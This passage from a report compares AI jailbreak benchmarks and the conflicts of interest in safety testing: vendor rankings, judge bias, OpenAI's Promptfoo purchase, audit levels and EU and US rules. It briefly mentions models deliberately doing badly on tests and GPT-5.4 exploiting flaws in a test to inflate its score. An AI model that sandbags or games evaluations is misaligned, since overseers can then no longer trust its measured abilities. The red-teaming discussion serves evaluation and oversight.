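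A government body could check a developer's claim more directly by repeating the developer's own test. To check Anthropic's new filter on Claude Fable 5, described earlier, the UK institute or its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could run the same technique on the same version. It could publish its result beside Anthropic's, along with the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks.

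### Do the rankings agree?

Vendor and outside results overlap too little for a proper comparison. MLCommons' jailbreak results are anonymous, F5 publishes only its top ten, and the models in the Cisco results discussed earlier are older than the ones FAR.AI tested. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3 have results from both F5 and FAR.AI in the summer of 2026. For a wider view, the table compares developers and ranks each model among those shown in the same column.

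| Developer | F5's CASI score, 2026 | Cisco's multi-turn attack success rate | FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks, random and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st: Claude Fable 5, 98.01 (August) | 1st: Claude Opus 4.5, 11.16% | Joint 1st: Claude Fable 5, 0 and 0 |
| OpenAI | No comparable model | 2nd: GPT-5.4, 24.68% | Joint 1st: GPT-5.6 Sol, 0 and 0 |
| Google | No comparable model | 3rd: Gemini 3 Pro, 73.35% | 3rd: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 and 231 |
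| xAI | 2nd: Grok 4.3, 16.25 (July) and 70.28 (August) | Unranked: Grok 4.1 Fast, which varied by 45 points with its reasoning mode | 4th: Grok 4.5, 63 and 385 |

F5 and FAR.AI both found that Claude Fable 5 resists attacks better than Grok 4.3, for which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in its first round. This agreement only mildly supports F5's ranking, because two unrelated rankings would put a pair of models in the same order half the time. The comparison also depends on the date, since F5's score for Grok 4.3 rose by 54 points in a month.

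Cisco and FAR.AI both rank Google's model well behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's. They tested different versions of the models, which weakens the comparison, but the pattern may reflect lasting differences between the companies. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. A bank could take the agreement between Cisco and FAR.AI as a reason to examine a Google model's safeguards more closely, though Google has since released newer models.

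### Different questions and different methods

Some results seem to conflict only because they measure different things. Franco got harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 in 2.72% of attempts, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Both can be right, because a universal jailbreak has to work on more than three quarters of the requests in an area. Even 1,500 attacks that each worked on 70% of the requests would count as zero universal jailbreaks.

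AILuminate's ordinary safety grade measures how a model replies to undisguised requests, so a model could earn a Very Good and still have a universal jailbreak. A model that refuses almost everything could do well with F5 or FAR.AI but badly on Artificial Analysis' index. Better methods would not make those results agree, because the tests measure different things.

Other disagreements come from the method. The random and expert searches both looked for universal jailbreaks in the same models, but Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro in the random search and 1.7 times as many in the expert search. Reasoning settings also affect scores. FAR.AI ran both models at their highest reasoning level, which usually makes a model harder to break, while Cisco's result for Grok 4.1 Fast shows how much turning reasoning off could change a score.

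A common scale for the seriousness of jailbreaks would make test results easier to compare. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of model developers, proposed one in November. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. F5 currently combines severity and difficulty in a formula that outsiders can't check, and FAR.AI mostly counts how widely an attack works. If both graded their successful attacks on the same scale, a buyer could see whether they had found equally serious problems.

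### A study that would compare the benchmarks

The studies of testing tools described earlier compare the tools with each other, with human labels or with planted weaknesses. None tested whether a vendor's ranking of models predicts the results of an outside benchmark.

A study comparing vendor and outside rankings would need more models than currently appear in both. Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly about 4% of the time. With ten models, a rank correlation above about 0.65 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The ten should include weak and strong models from several developers, and at least one downloaded open model that can't change during the study.

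F5, Cisco, FAR.AI and MLCommons would test the same model versions in the same week, with the same reasoning settings and filters. Each would use its own attacks and judge, and submit its scores before seeing anyone else's. An outside team would then have people label a sample of the replies from every test, including replies that the judges had passed. If two rankings moved closer together after the team corrected for judge errors, the judges had caused part of the disagreement. If the rankings still differed as much, the team could swap the attack sets to test whether the choice of attacks was responsible.

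The last step, which would matter most to the bank, would be to put each of the ten models into the same copy of the bank's agent, with the same refund rules and payment tools, and have skilled attackers try to obtain money or customer data. A benchmark is useful for choosing the bank's model if its ranking predicts which agents give up money or data. The single-prompt tests might predict this poorly, since a model that never explains how to build a weapon may still grant a refund to a customer who lies about a missing parcel.

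## Conflicts of interest in safety testing

Most organisations that publish safety scores would gain more from some results than from others. The tester chooses the attack goals, the number of attempts, the judge and the results to publish, and each choice can change a score considerably. A tester who makes several defensible choices that push the score in the same direction can produce a badly biased result without falsifying any data. The direction of the bias depends on who runs the test and who pays for it.

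### Developers that test their own models

A model developer gains from a low attack success rate, so its own tests are likely to make its model look safer than it is. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury criticised the usual practice, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI systems from outside, so she stood to benefit from a shift to outside evaluation.

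Deployers face the same temptation. Promptfoo's *About the Grader* explains that a user can read the judge's reasoning for each result and change a fail to a pass. This is useful because judges make mistakes, but a team waiting to launch has more reason to look for false alarms than for missed attacks. Suppose 20 of the bank's 200 attacks succeed. The judge misses six of them and wrongly flags six others, so it still reports the correct rate of 10%. If the team corrects only the false alarms, the reported rate falls to 7%, even though every correction was right.

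The developers' best reply is that they can run harder tests than outsiders can. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, describes an in-house attacking model that OpenAI used to strengthen GPT-5.6 against prompt injection and kept unreleased because it worked too well. OpenAI also retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to find out how dangerous a criminal could make it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few outsiders have the infrastructure for this, so the company asked outside experts to review its methods rather than repeat the work. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to their comments.

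These are good reasons for developers to test their own models, but they don't make a published score more reliable. If a developer trains a model to resist an in-house attacker and then reports that attacker's success rate, a low rate might mean only that the model has learned that attacker's usual methods.

### Vendors that sell both tests and guardrails

A vendor that sells guardrails benefits when a model looks dangerous without its product and safe with it, and its choice of test attacks can produce both results. Suppose the vendor collects attacks that work well on unprotected models and tunes its guardrail to block them. The success rate of those attacks might fall from 40% to 2%, so the guardrail appears to stop 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. For attacks the vendor has never seen, the rate might fall only from 15% to 9%, a reduction of 40%. Young found a gap of this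 kind in real guardrails, as described earlier.

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists Adversa AI, Gray Swan and Enkrypt AI as selling both red teaming and protection for running systems. F5 and Cisco rank models and also sell security products.

Companies that sell protection for AI models have an incentive to exaggerate the risks of unprotected models, but their published results only partly fit this bias. Cisco's researchers chose attack prompts partly for their high success rate, which makes unprotected models look more dangerous. However, F5 gave Claude Fable 5 a nearly perfect score, which gives buyers less reason to purchase extra protection. A company that publishes a ranking also needs buyers to find it useful, and they wouldn't if every model scored badly.

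A vendor that sells only tests has some reason to exaggerate its findings too, because a tool that finds nothing is hard to sell. That incentive would encourage errors like the apparently inflated success rate in Dreadnode's case study, discussed earlier. But it may have been an honest mistake, and readers can see it from the paper's own table.

A testing vendor's incentive reverses when the owner of a system pays for a report to show its customers. A company that sells ready-made AI support agents to banks wants a low attack success rate and may not rehire a vendor that reports a high one. The same vendor could therefore exaggerate the danger in its advertising and understate it in a client's report.

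### Testers that need the developer's money or access

An outside evaluator who hopes for another contract from a developer, or for early access to its next model, could report findings that are too favourable. Bias may also enter after testing, when somebody decides which findings to publish.

OpenAI published some of its terms for outside assessors in November 2025. It offers to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. The payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an assessor can still worry about whether OpenAI will invite it back.

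Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. One contract excerpt requires written approval before any publication and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Another exempts noncommercial research from the confidentiality rules if the results come from a publicly available version. OpenAI therefore has the most control over tests done before release, when the results could still change or delay a launch.

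There is a case for giving OpenAI some control over what assessors publish. It has given them models with fewer safeguards, and has let some of them read a model's written reasoning, which can reveal that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test. Few companies would provide such access without some control. The evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after going through OpenAI's review. But readers can't tell from those reports whether the review removed anything important, or whether OpenAI refused to approve others.

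In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI announced a closer arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will work in a secure environment on its premises. The protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication. Working inside the company should let assessors see more, but could also make them more dependent on its goodwill.

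### Judges made by a company under test

A model judge might be too lenient when it scores replies that resemble its own. It might also share a blind spot with the target. If a developer's training has led both models to accept a certain kind of false refund claim, the target will pay the refund and the judge won't flag the error. Either problem would make that developer's models look too safe compared with others.

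Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against two agents, one built on developer A's model and the other on developer B's. The judge, made by developer A, detects 60% of the successful attacks on A's agent and 80% of those on B's. If it raises no false alarms, the measured success rates will be 6% for A's agent and 8% for B's. Running more attacks would not correct this false difference and would make it look more certain.

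The direction of this bias is harder to predict than that of the others, because a judge might also be better at spotting evasions typical of its own developer's models. FAR.AI's check of its own judge, an OpenAI model, was inconclusive because the sample contained no successful attacks on OpenAI's models.

Promptfoo uses OpenAI's GPT-5 by default both to write attacks and as the judge, though users can choose another judge, including a model that runs on their own computer. Promptfoo recommends keeping an OpenAI model for writing attacks and warns that some other providers, such as Anthropic, may close the account of a customer who generates harmful test cases. AI developers' usage rules can therefore influence which models write the tests.

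If the bank builds its agent on an OpenAI model and keeps these defaults, OpenAI models will write the attacks, answer them and judge the answers. OpenAI also became the buyer of the testing tool in March 2026.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, and by March 16 Promptfoo said it had joined OpenAI. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company they founded in 2024 had 23 employees, that more than 350,000 developers had used its software, and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it.

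OpenAI and Promptfoo did not disclose the acquisition price. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives a reported valuation of $86 million, but this dates from a July 2025 funding round and isn't what OpenAI paid.

OpenAI bought the company mainly for use in Frontier, OpenAI's platform where businesses build and run AI agents. It plans to build automated red teaming into Frontier and add reports that customers can use to document their tests. A bank that built its agent there could get the model, the platform, the adversarial tests and the evidence for its regulator from one supplier. Built-in testing could help engineers catch faults early, but a bank that relied only on those reports would be relying on the supplier to assess its own model.

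OpenAI said it would continue building Promptfoo's open-source project. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that OpenAI also pledged to keep the current licence and support existing customers. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote that it would remain a tool for "any AI model or application" and would support a diverse range of providers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention other developers' models. In these statements, neither OpenAI nor the founders promised that OpenAI would stay out of decisions about attacks and grading.

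The main promises appear to have held so far. In April, Promptfoo's project page still offered comparisons of models from several developers, including Anthropic. In November, Agent Security Index found that Promptfoo still had the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it, and that a new version had come out on October 25. The current instructions still explain how to use other companies' models as attacker, target or judge.

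Promptfoo has also become more important to OpenAI's customers. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced it was winding down Evals, its own product for testing applications, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. OpenAI's *Red teaming* directs developers to Promptfoo for open-source testing and offers large companies a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming. The page doesn't specify whether the service uses Promptfoo's software.

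The OpenAI defaults are weak evidence that the purchase changed anything. The instructions also recommend GPT-4.1, which was an old model by March 2026, so at least some of this advice is probably older than the purchase. A small company might have picked OpenAI's models because they were good and widely available, but the defaults now bring business to Promptfoo's owner.

OpenAI could keep every promise and still gain an advantage. It could train its models on Promptfoo's new attacks before anyone else sees them, or reserve the best attacks for Frontier. It could also be slow to add attacks that work unusually well on its own models. Each would make OpenAI's models look safer than competing models in a Promptfoo scan. There are no reports of any of this happening in the accounts of the purchase.

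### How far open code helps

Promptfoo's open code is the strongest reply to worries about its ownership. Anyone can read the grading instructions, compare them with last year's version and report a suspicious change. If OpenAI neglected or skewed the project, the licence would allow other programmers to maintain their own copy. The project had more than 248 contributors when OpenAI announced the deal. F5's prompts and weights are private, so outsiders cannot inspect them, track changes or maintain their own copy.

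But the attacks in a Promptfoo scan come from a remote service by default, and the code on the tester's computer doesn't show which models or instructions that service uses. A tester can switch off the remote service and generate attacks locally, but Promptfoo warns that these attacks may be worse and that their quality is low with most models.

Promptfoo's free version also has a limit of 10,000 probes a month, where a probe is a single request to the target. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes 1,140 attacks. If each attack were a ten-turn conversation, one run would take 11,400 requests, which is over the limit. A volunteer who wanted to check Promptfoo's results thoroughly might therefore have to pay OpenAI.

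The Next Web reports, citing Promptfoo's website, that teams at Anthropic and Google have used the tool. Because of the remote service, these teams would now also have to consider what OpenAI, a competitor, might learn from a scan about weaknesses in their products.

### Other purchases of testing firms

Security companies have bought, or agreed to buy, several other testing vendors. Agent Security Index gives the dates of the three most recent deals in the table.

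| Testing vendor | Buyer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Bought in 2025 |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Bought |
| SPLX | Zscaler, a security company | Announced November 3, 2025 |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda, which distributes software for data science | Announced August 4, 2026 |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike, a security company | Agreed November 3, 2026, and not complete by November 9 |

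These deals are still a small share of mergers and acquisitions in the security industry. SecurityWeek counted 426 in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies of any kind, up from eight the year before.

Buying a testing company can change its incentives even if its tests stay the same. If CrowdStrike completes its purchase of Dreadnode, an alarming result from a Dreadnode test could help sell CrowdStrike's protection as well as more testing. The Dreadnode studies discussed earlier came out before the agreement, so this incentive can't explain their results. A large owner can also improve a testing tool by paying for more engineers, and a tester that works beside a guardrail team may get faults fixed sooner.

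Buyers who want to avoid these companies still have choices, but the most popular free tools mostly belong to AI companies. Agent Security Index ranks ten open-source tools by stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Four of the top five belong to OpenAI, NVIDIA, Tencent and Microsoft, all of which develop models. The other belongs to Giskard, a testing vendor. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is sixth. AgentDojo, from the university ETH Zurich, is tenth and tests how agents handle prompt injection.

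### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that a tester's pay can change its findings comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported them to the regulator.

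The audit system already had safeguards. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its licence. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all considered the reports unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

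The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
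- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit 29% of the time. Many of their false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

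Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These auditors did better under the new rules than under the old ones, so the new system didn't work simply by attracting more honest people. Some psychologists have argued that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment suggests that better incentives can overcome at least part of that problem.

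Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from breaking the financial link between auditor and factory. The repeat measurements might have caused much of the improvement. The researchers think the changes support one another. Without random assignment, for example, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win business, even if somebody checked a fifth of its readings.

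Another study compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, but its results also suggest that conflicts of interest affect ratings.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A company can also bias a benchmark by choosing which results to publish, even if every measurement is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a popular website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes, so it measures which answers people prefer, not safety.

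"The Leaderboard Illusion" analyzed records of about two million contests between models on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that Chatbot Arena had let a few developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

The best of many test scores is usually partly due to luck. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, and attacks succeed against each of them exactly 10% of the time. The developer tests each version with a fresh set of 200 attacks. By chance alone, the best-scoring version will have a measured attack success rate of about 6% on average. If the developer publishes that number, the model will look much safer than it is, although nobody has altered a result. An outsider who repeated the test on the chosen version would probably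 get close to 10%.

Frequent testing also gave some developers more data to learn from. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of this data. As the data's share of the training material rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. If developers could practise on a safety benchmark's prompts, their models' scores could improve in the same way.

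Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a model developer that competes on Chatbot Arena and had complained to its organisers about how often they showed its model. Cohere stood to gain from changes to the rules. The paper discloses this, and its researchers also included people from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. The researchers acknowledge that private testing can be legitimate while a model is in development, but it becomes a problem when the developer can hide scores it doesn't like.

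### Applying this evidence to AI safety scores

Neither study measured bias in AI safety testing, so the argument that conflicts of interest distort safety scores rests mainly on incentives and analogy. The analogies fit some conflicts better than others.

Pollution testing in Gujarat is most like the case where the seller of a support agent hires a testing vendor and shows the report to banks. In both cases, the tested company chooses and pays the tester, and other people rely on the result. Bias is easier in AI testing because an attack success rate depends on choices about goals, attempts and judging, whereas a pollution reading has a true value that a second engineer can check. An AI tester can therefore favour its client without reporting anything false. However, the pressure on AI testers may be weaker, because a factory with a bad report could face a fine or closure, while most companies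 that fail an AI security test face nothing so severe.

The results from Gujarat apply much less to a bank that hires a vendor to test the bank's agent privately. The bank will lose money if the vendor misses a way to steal refunds, so it wants an accurate report. It may prefer a lenient report if the test is mainly meant to satisfy a regulator.

Reputation doesn't always keep testing vendors honest. A vendor known for missing serious faults should lose customers who want to find them, but a reputation for leniency helps it win customers who want a clean report, as it helped the auditors in Gujarat. Reputation also works slowly in AI testing, because a bank that suffers no fraud can't tell whether its tester did good work or no skilled attacker tried.

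Selective publication has happened on Chatbot Arena, an important AI ranking. It would have the same statistical effect on a safety benchmark, since the lowest of many noisy attack success rates tends to be too low. It is less clear how often developers have the opportunity to publish safety scores selectively. F5 and Cisco choose which models to test, so a developer can't easily withdraw a bad score, but it has complete control over the tests in its own system card.

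Replacing vendors with outside evaluators would remove only some conflicts of interest. Academic and non-profit researchers get more attention for breaking a famous model than for failing to break it, which could make models look more dangerous than they are. MLCommons relies on volunteers from companies it may grade, and FAR.AI does not name a funder in its leaderboard report. An evaluator that depends on grants may also have reason to emphasize the risks its funders care about.

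Promptfoo is well suited to measuring one of these biases directly. Researchers could collect replies from agents built on models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and have people decide which attacks succeeded without knowing whose model wrote each reply. Three judge models, one from each company, could then assess the same replies. If OpenAI's judge missed 40% of the successful attacks against OpenAI's models and 20% of those against the others, while the other two judges missed 20% everywhere, that would be strong evidence of bias towards OpenAI's models.

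To look for an effect of the purchase itself, researchers could compare the last version of Promptfoo before March 2026 with the current one, using the same target models and the same judge. They would have to generate the attacks locally, because the remote service may have changed for both versions. If the newer version was easier on OpenAI's models but not on anyone else's, they could read the public code to find the change responsible.

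## Rules and practices meant to make testing independent

Experiments like these could detect bias in a testing tool after it has appeared. Rules about who tests, who pays and who publishes are meant to prevent it. "Independent" is too vague a word for such rules, because a test can be independent in one way and not in another. Six narrower questions are easier to check against a contract or a report:

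- Who chose the tester?
- Who paid?
- What could the tester see and use?
- Who designed the test, including the attack goals and the judge?
- Who could edit, delay or block the findings?
- Does the tester sell a remedy for the problems it finds?

### METR's test of GPT-5

Several outside groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. One of them, the non-profit METR, measured the model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability. This tested ability rather than resistance to jailbreaks, but the same six questions apply. The answers come mostly from the terms OpenAI published that November.

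| Question | METR's test of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Who chose the tester? | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who paid? | OpenAI offers all assessors money or free use of its models, whatever they find, and some decline |
| What could the tester see? | An early version of the model and its written reasoning |
| Who designed the test? | METR |
| Who could block publication? | OpenAI, which had to approve the report |
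| Does the tester sell a remedy? | No |

METR had real control over the method and nothing to sell after the test. Its independence was weaker in that it relied on the developer's invitation and approval, both of which it disclosed in its report on the model. Strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. If a developer can block publication, an alarming result from a well-designed test may never reach the bank that needs it.

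One of the contract excerpts also counts the tester's own results, and even the terms of the contract, as OpenAI's confidential information. A tester bound by that wording would need permission to tell readers what it had agreed to. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except those covering trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR's contract may have been different.

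### Audits with four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit set up to promote such audits. The paper's 48 authors also include people from universities, think tanks, METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. Not every author endorses every claim. Some of these organisations would probably get more work if audits became normal.

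Eight principles cover an audit's risks, breadth, level of confidence, access, monitoring over time, independence, method and reporting. The argument for breadth is that an accurate test of one product can still mislead. A developer might submit its best-protected model while running a less protected version for a large customer, or relax a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes significantly.

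Several of their recommendations directly address the six questions. Auditors should choose their own measures, and the company shouldn't watch the tests or train on the questions without permission. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but its objections should go on the record. The public may get a shortened report, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full one.

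An audit firm should also keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid depending on one client. In other industries, dependence is often considered a concern when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that charged $1 million for an audit would need at least $10 million in annual fees to stay within the 10% limit. Few specialist AI testers are likely to be that large, and Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit may have to be higher in such a small industry.

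Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length and access | Main independence safeguards | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with ordinary access to several model versions and some internal information | Disclosure of conflicts | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, internal records and staff interviews | Cooling-off periods, varied income and published terms | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
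| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | Payment from someone other than the company | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several separately chosen audit teams, probably with government involvement | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and $1 million or more for AAL-2, and stress that these are rough guesses. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits.

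The table shows a weakness in the plan. It requires payment to be separated from the company only at AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues consider very difficult to achieve today. Until then, developers could keep paying their auditors directly, as the factories in Gujarat did, though with more disclosure. Brundage and colleagues recognize the danger and wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. They also want an official body, modelled on the board the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, to inspect the auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

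### Paying testers from a common pool

Pooled funding is one way to separate the tester's income from the company under test. Developers pay into a fund, and the fund pays the testers. If five developers each contributed $1.2 million a year, the fund could buy each of them a $1 million AAL-2 audit and have $1 million left to repeat some of the measurements.

The fund also has to choose the testers, because developers could otherwise still give the work to lenient ones. The same problem could return if the developers ran the fund together, since they might all prefer lenient testers. A board that included deployers, insurers and public officials would have more reason to choose strict ones. Contributions would need to follow a fixed formula, such as a share of revenue, so that a company couldn't cut its payment after a bad report.

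Deployers could pool money for testing too. Suppose ten banks are considering the same ready-made support agent. Each could pay a tenth of the cost of one thorough test, and together they could choose the tester and agree on the attack goals. They would not have to rely on a report the seller commissioned, and the banks paying for the test would be the ones that lose money if the tester misses a fault. The seller would still have to grant access, but ten potential customers would have more leverage than one.

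### Protecting researchers who test without permission

A researcher who tests a public product without an invitation doesn't depend on the developer to choose them, pay them or approve their findings. But the developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to defeat the product's safeguards, so the researcher could lose their account or face legal action.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbour", a law or a developer's promise that protects good-faith testing. The protection would depend on the researcher following accepted practices, and people harmed by a careless test should still have a remedy. A safe harbour makes testing and publication safer, but an uninvited researcher would still see only what an ordinary customer sees and would probably have to find their own funding.

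### Guidance on designing and reporting tests

Even an auditor with no conflicts of interest can run a bad test. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives advice to outside testers. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Kenya.

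The network advises testers to define what they are measuring before they start, use the same scoring for every model, record each change to the test, and check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automating scoring can lead testers to favour whatever a machine scores easily. At the bank, that could mean many tests of refunds, which appear in the payment records, and few of misleading advice, which those records don't show.

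This guidance mainly covers measuring what models can do. It leaves out red teaming and tests of agents, so the bank can use its advice on measurement but will need another source on how to attack a support agent.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) covers attacks. OpenAI wants each report to state whether it measures a model's best performance, compares several models or tests safeguards, because each purpose needs a different set-up. It also wants reports to describe the exact system, the tools, the number of attempts and the cost.

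Two of its examples show that, without this information, a reader who saw only one score could badly misjudge a model. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%.

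For tests of safeguards, OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. The bank could decide whether it is worried about a customer who tries three stories in an evening or a gang that spends a month trying to get past the safeguards, then give the tester the same time and tools as that attacker.

OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, and some of the guidance could help it dispute bad results. For instance, OpenAI warns that an attacker with too large a budget can make a problem look worse than it is. But it also urges testers to draw out a model's strongest performance, which tends to make the model look more dangerous. The more important limitation is that the guidance doesn't cover who pays the tester or who controls publication.

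The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, has published a report on how its members use outside assessors. It distinguishes three kinds of work:

- **Confirmation:** the outsider repeats or reviews the developer's own tests.
- **Robustness:** the outsider applies its own methods, which can include attacks on the safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** the outsider lends the developer expertise or extra staff.

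A developer could call any of these third-party assessment, but only the second gives the outsider control over the method. A bank that reads the phrase in a system card should therefore find out which kind took place.

The Forum describes its members' practices and doesn't set standards. It would let sufficiently separate staff inside a company carry out some open-ended assessments, whereas Brundage and colleagues don't regard a company's internal auditors as independent enough. Brundage and colleagues also want deep access, while the Forum wants outsiders to receive only the minimum information they need. Developers have legitimate secrets to protect, but an auditor who sees only what the company considers necessary can't easily discover what the company left out. The Forum lists funding and accreditation as future work.

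### What the law requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

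The Act itself doesn't require these developers to hire outsiders. Developers can also sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories agree to use qualified independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The International Network notes that the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to apply outside the test.

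The code defines independence to mean that an external evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free from its control when reaching conclusions. What counts as financial dependence is open to argument. One fee from OpenAI might not make a large auditor financially dependent, while the same fee could be half of a small non-profit's income.

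The code also contains a limited safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test released models responsibly, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This protects evaluators more than the terms in OpenAI's published contract excerpts, which require written approval to publish and set no deadline for giving it.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved with a new model. The law neither requires developers to hire outside evaluators nor defines what makes an evaluator independent. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. New York's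 RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also concentrates on the largest developers and the most serious harms. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two state laws only partly cover deliberate misuse. Ordinary refund fraud is far below the scale of harm the laws address.

### What the law requires of deployers

These duties don't apply to a bank that only uses another company's model. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as judging whether a person should get a loan. Deployers of AI systems for these uses must follow the supplier's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor how the system performs. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. An agent that only answers questions and issues refunds probably doesn't count as high-risk.

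The Act sets strict independence rules for the official bodies that certify some high-risk systems. These bodies can't have helped design the system or advised its supplier, and they must also be independent of the supplier's competitors. But suppliers of most systems on the list can assess their own compliance, so these bodies will not review those systems.

For a European bank, the Digital Operational Resilience Act is more relevant than laws specific to AI. The Act has applied since January 2025 and requires banks to test the technology behind critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers must be independent, but they can be the bank's own staff if the bank prevents conflicts of interest. An AI support agent that can move money might well fall under this rule.

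None of these laws certifies red-teaming tools, sets a maximum error rate for judges, or stops a company from selling both a scanner and a guardrail, so deployers have to check these things themselves.

### OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor

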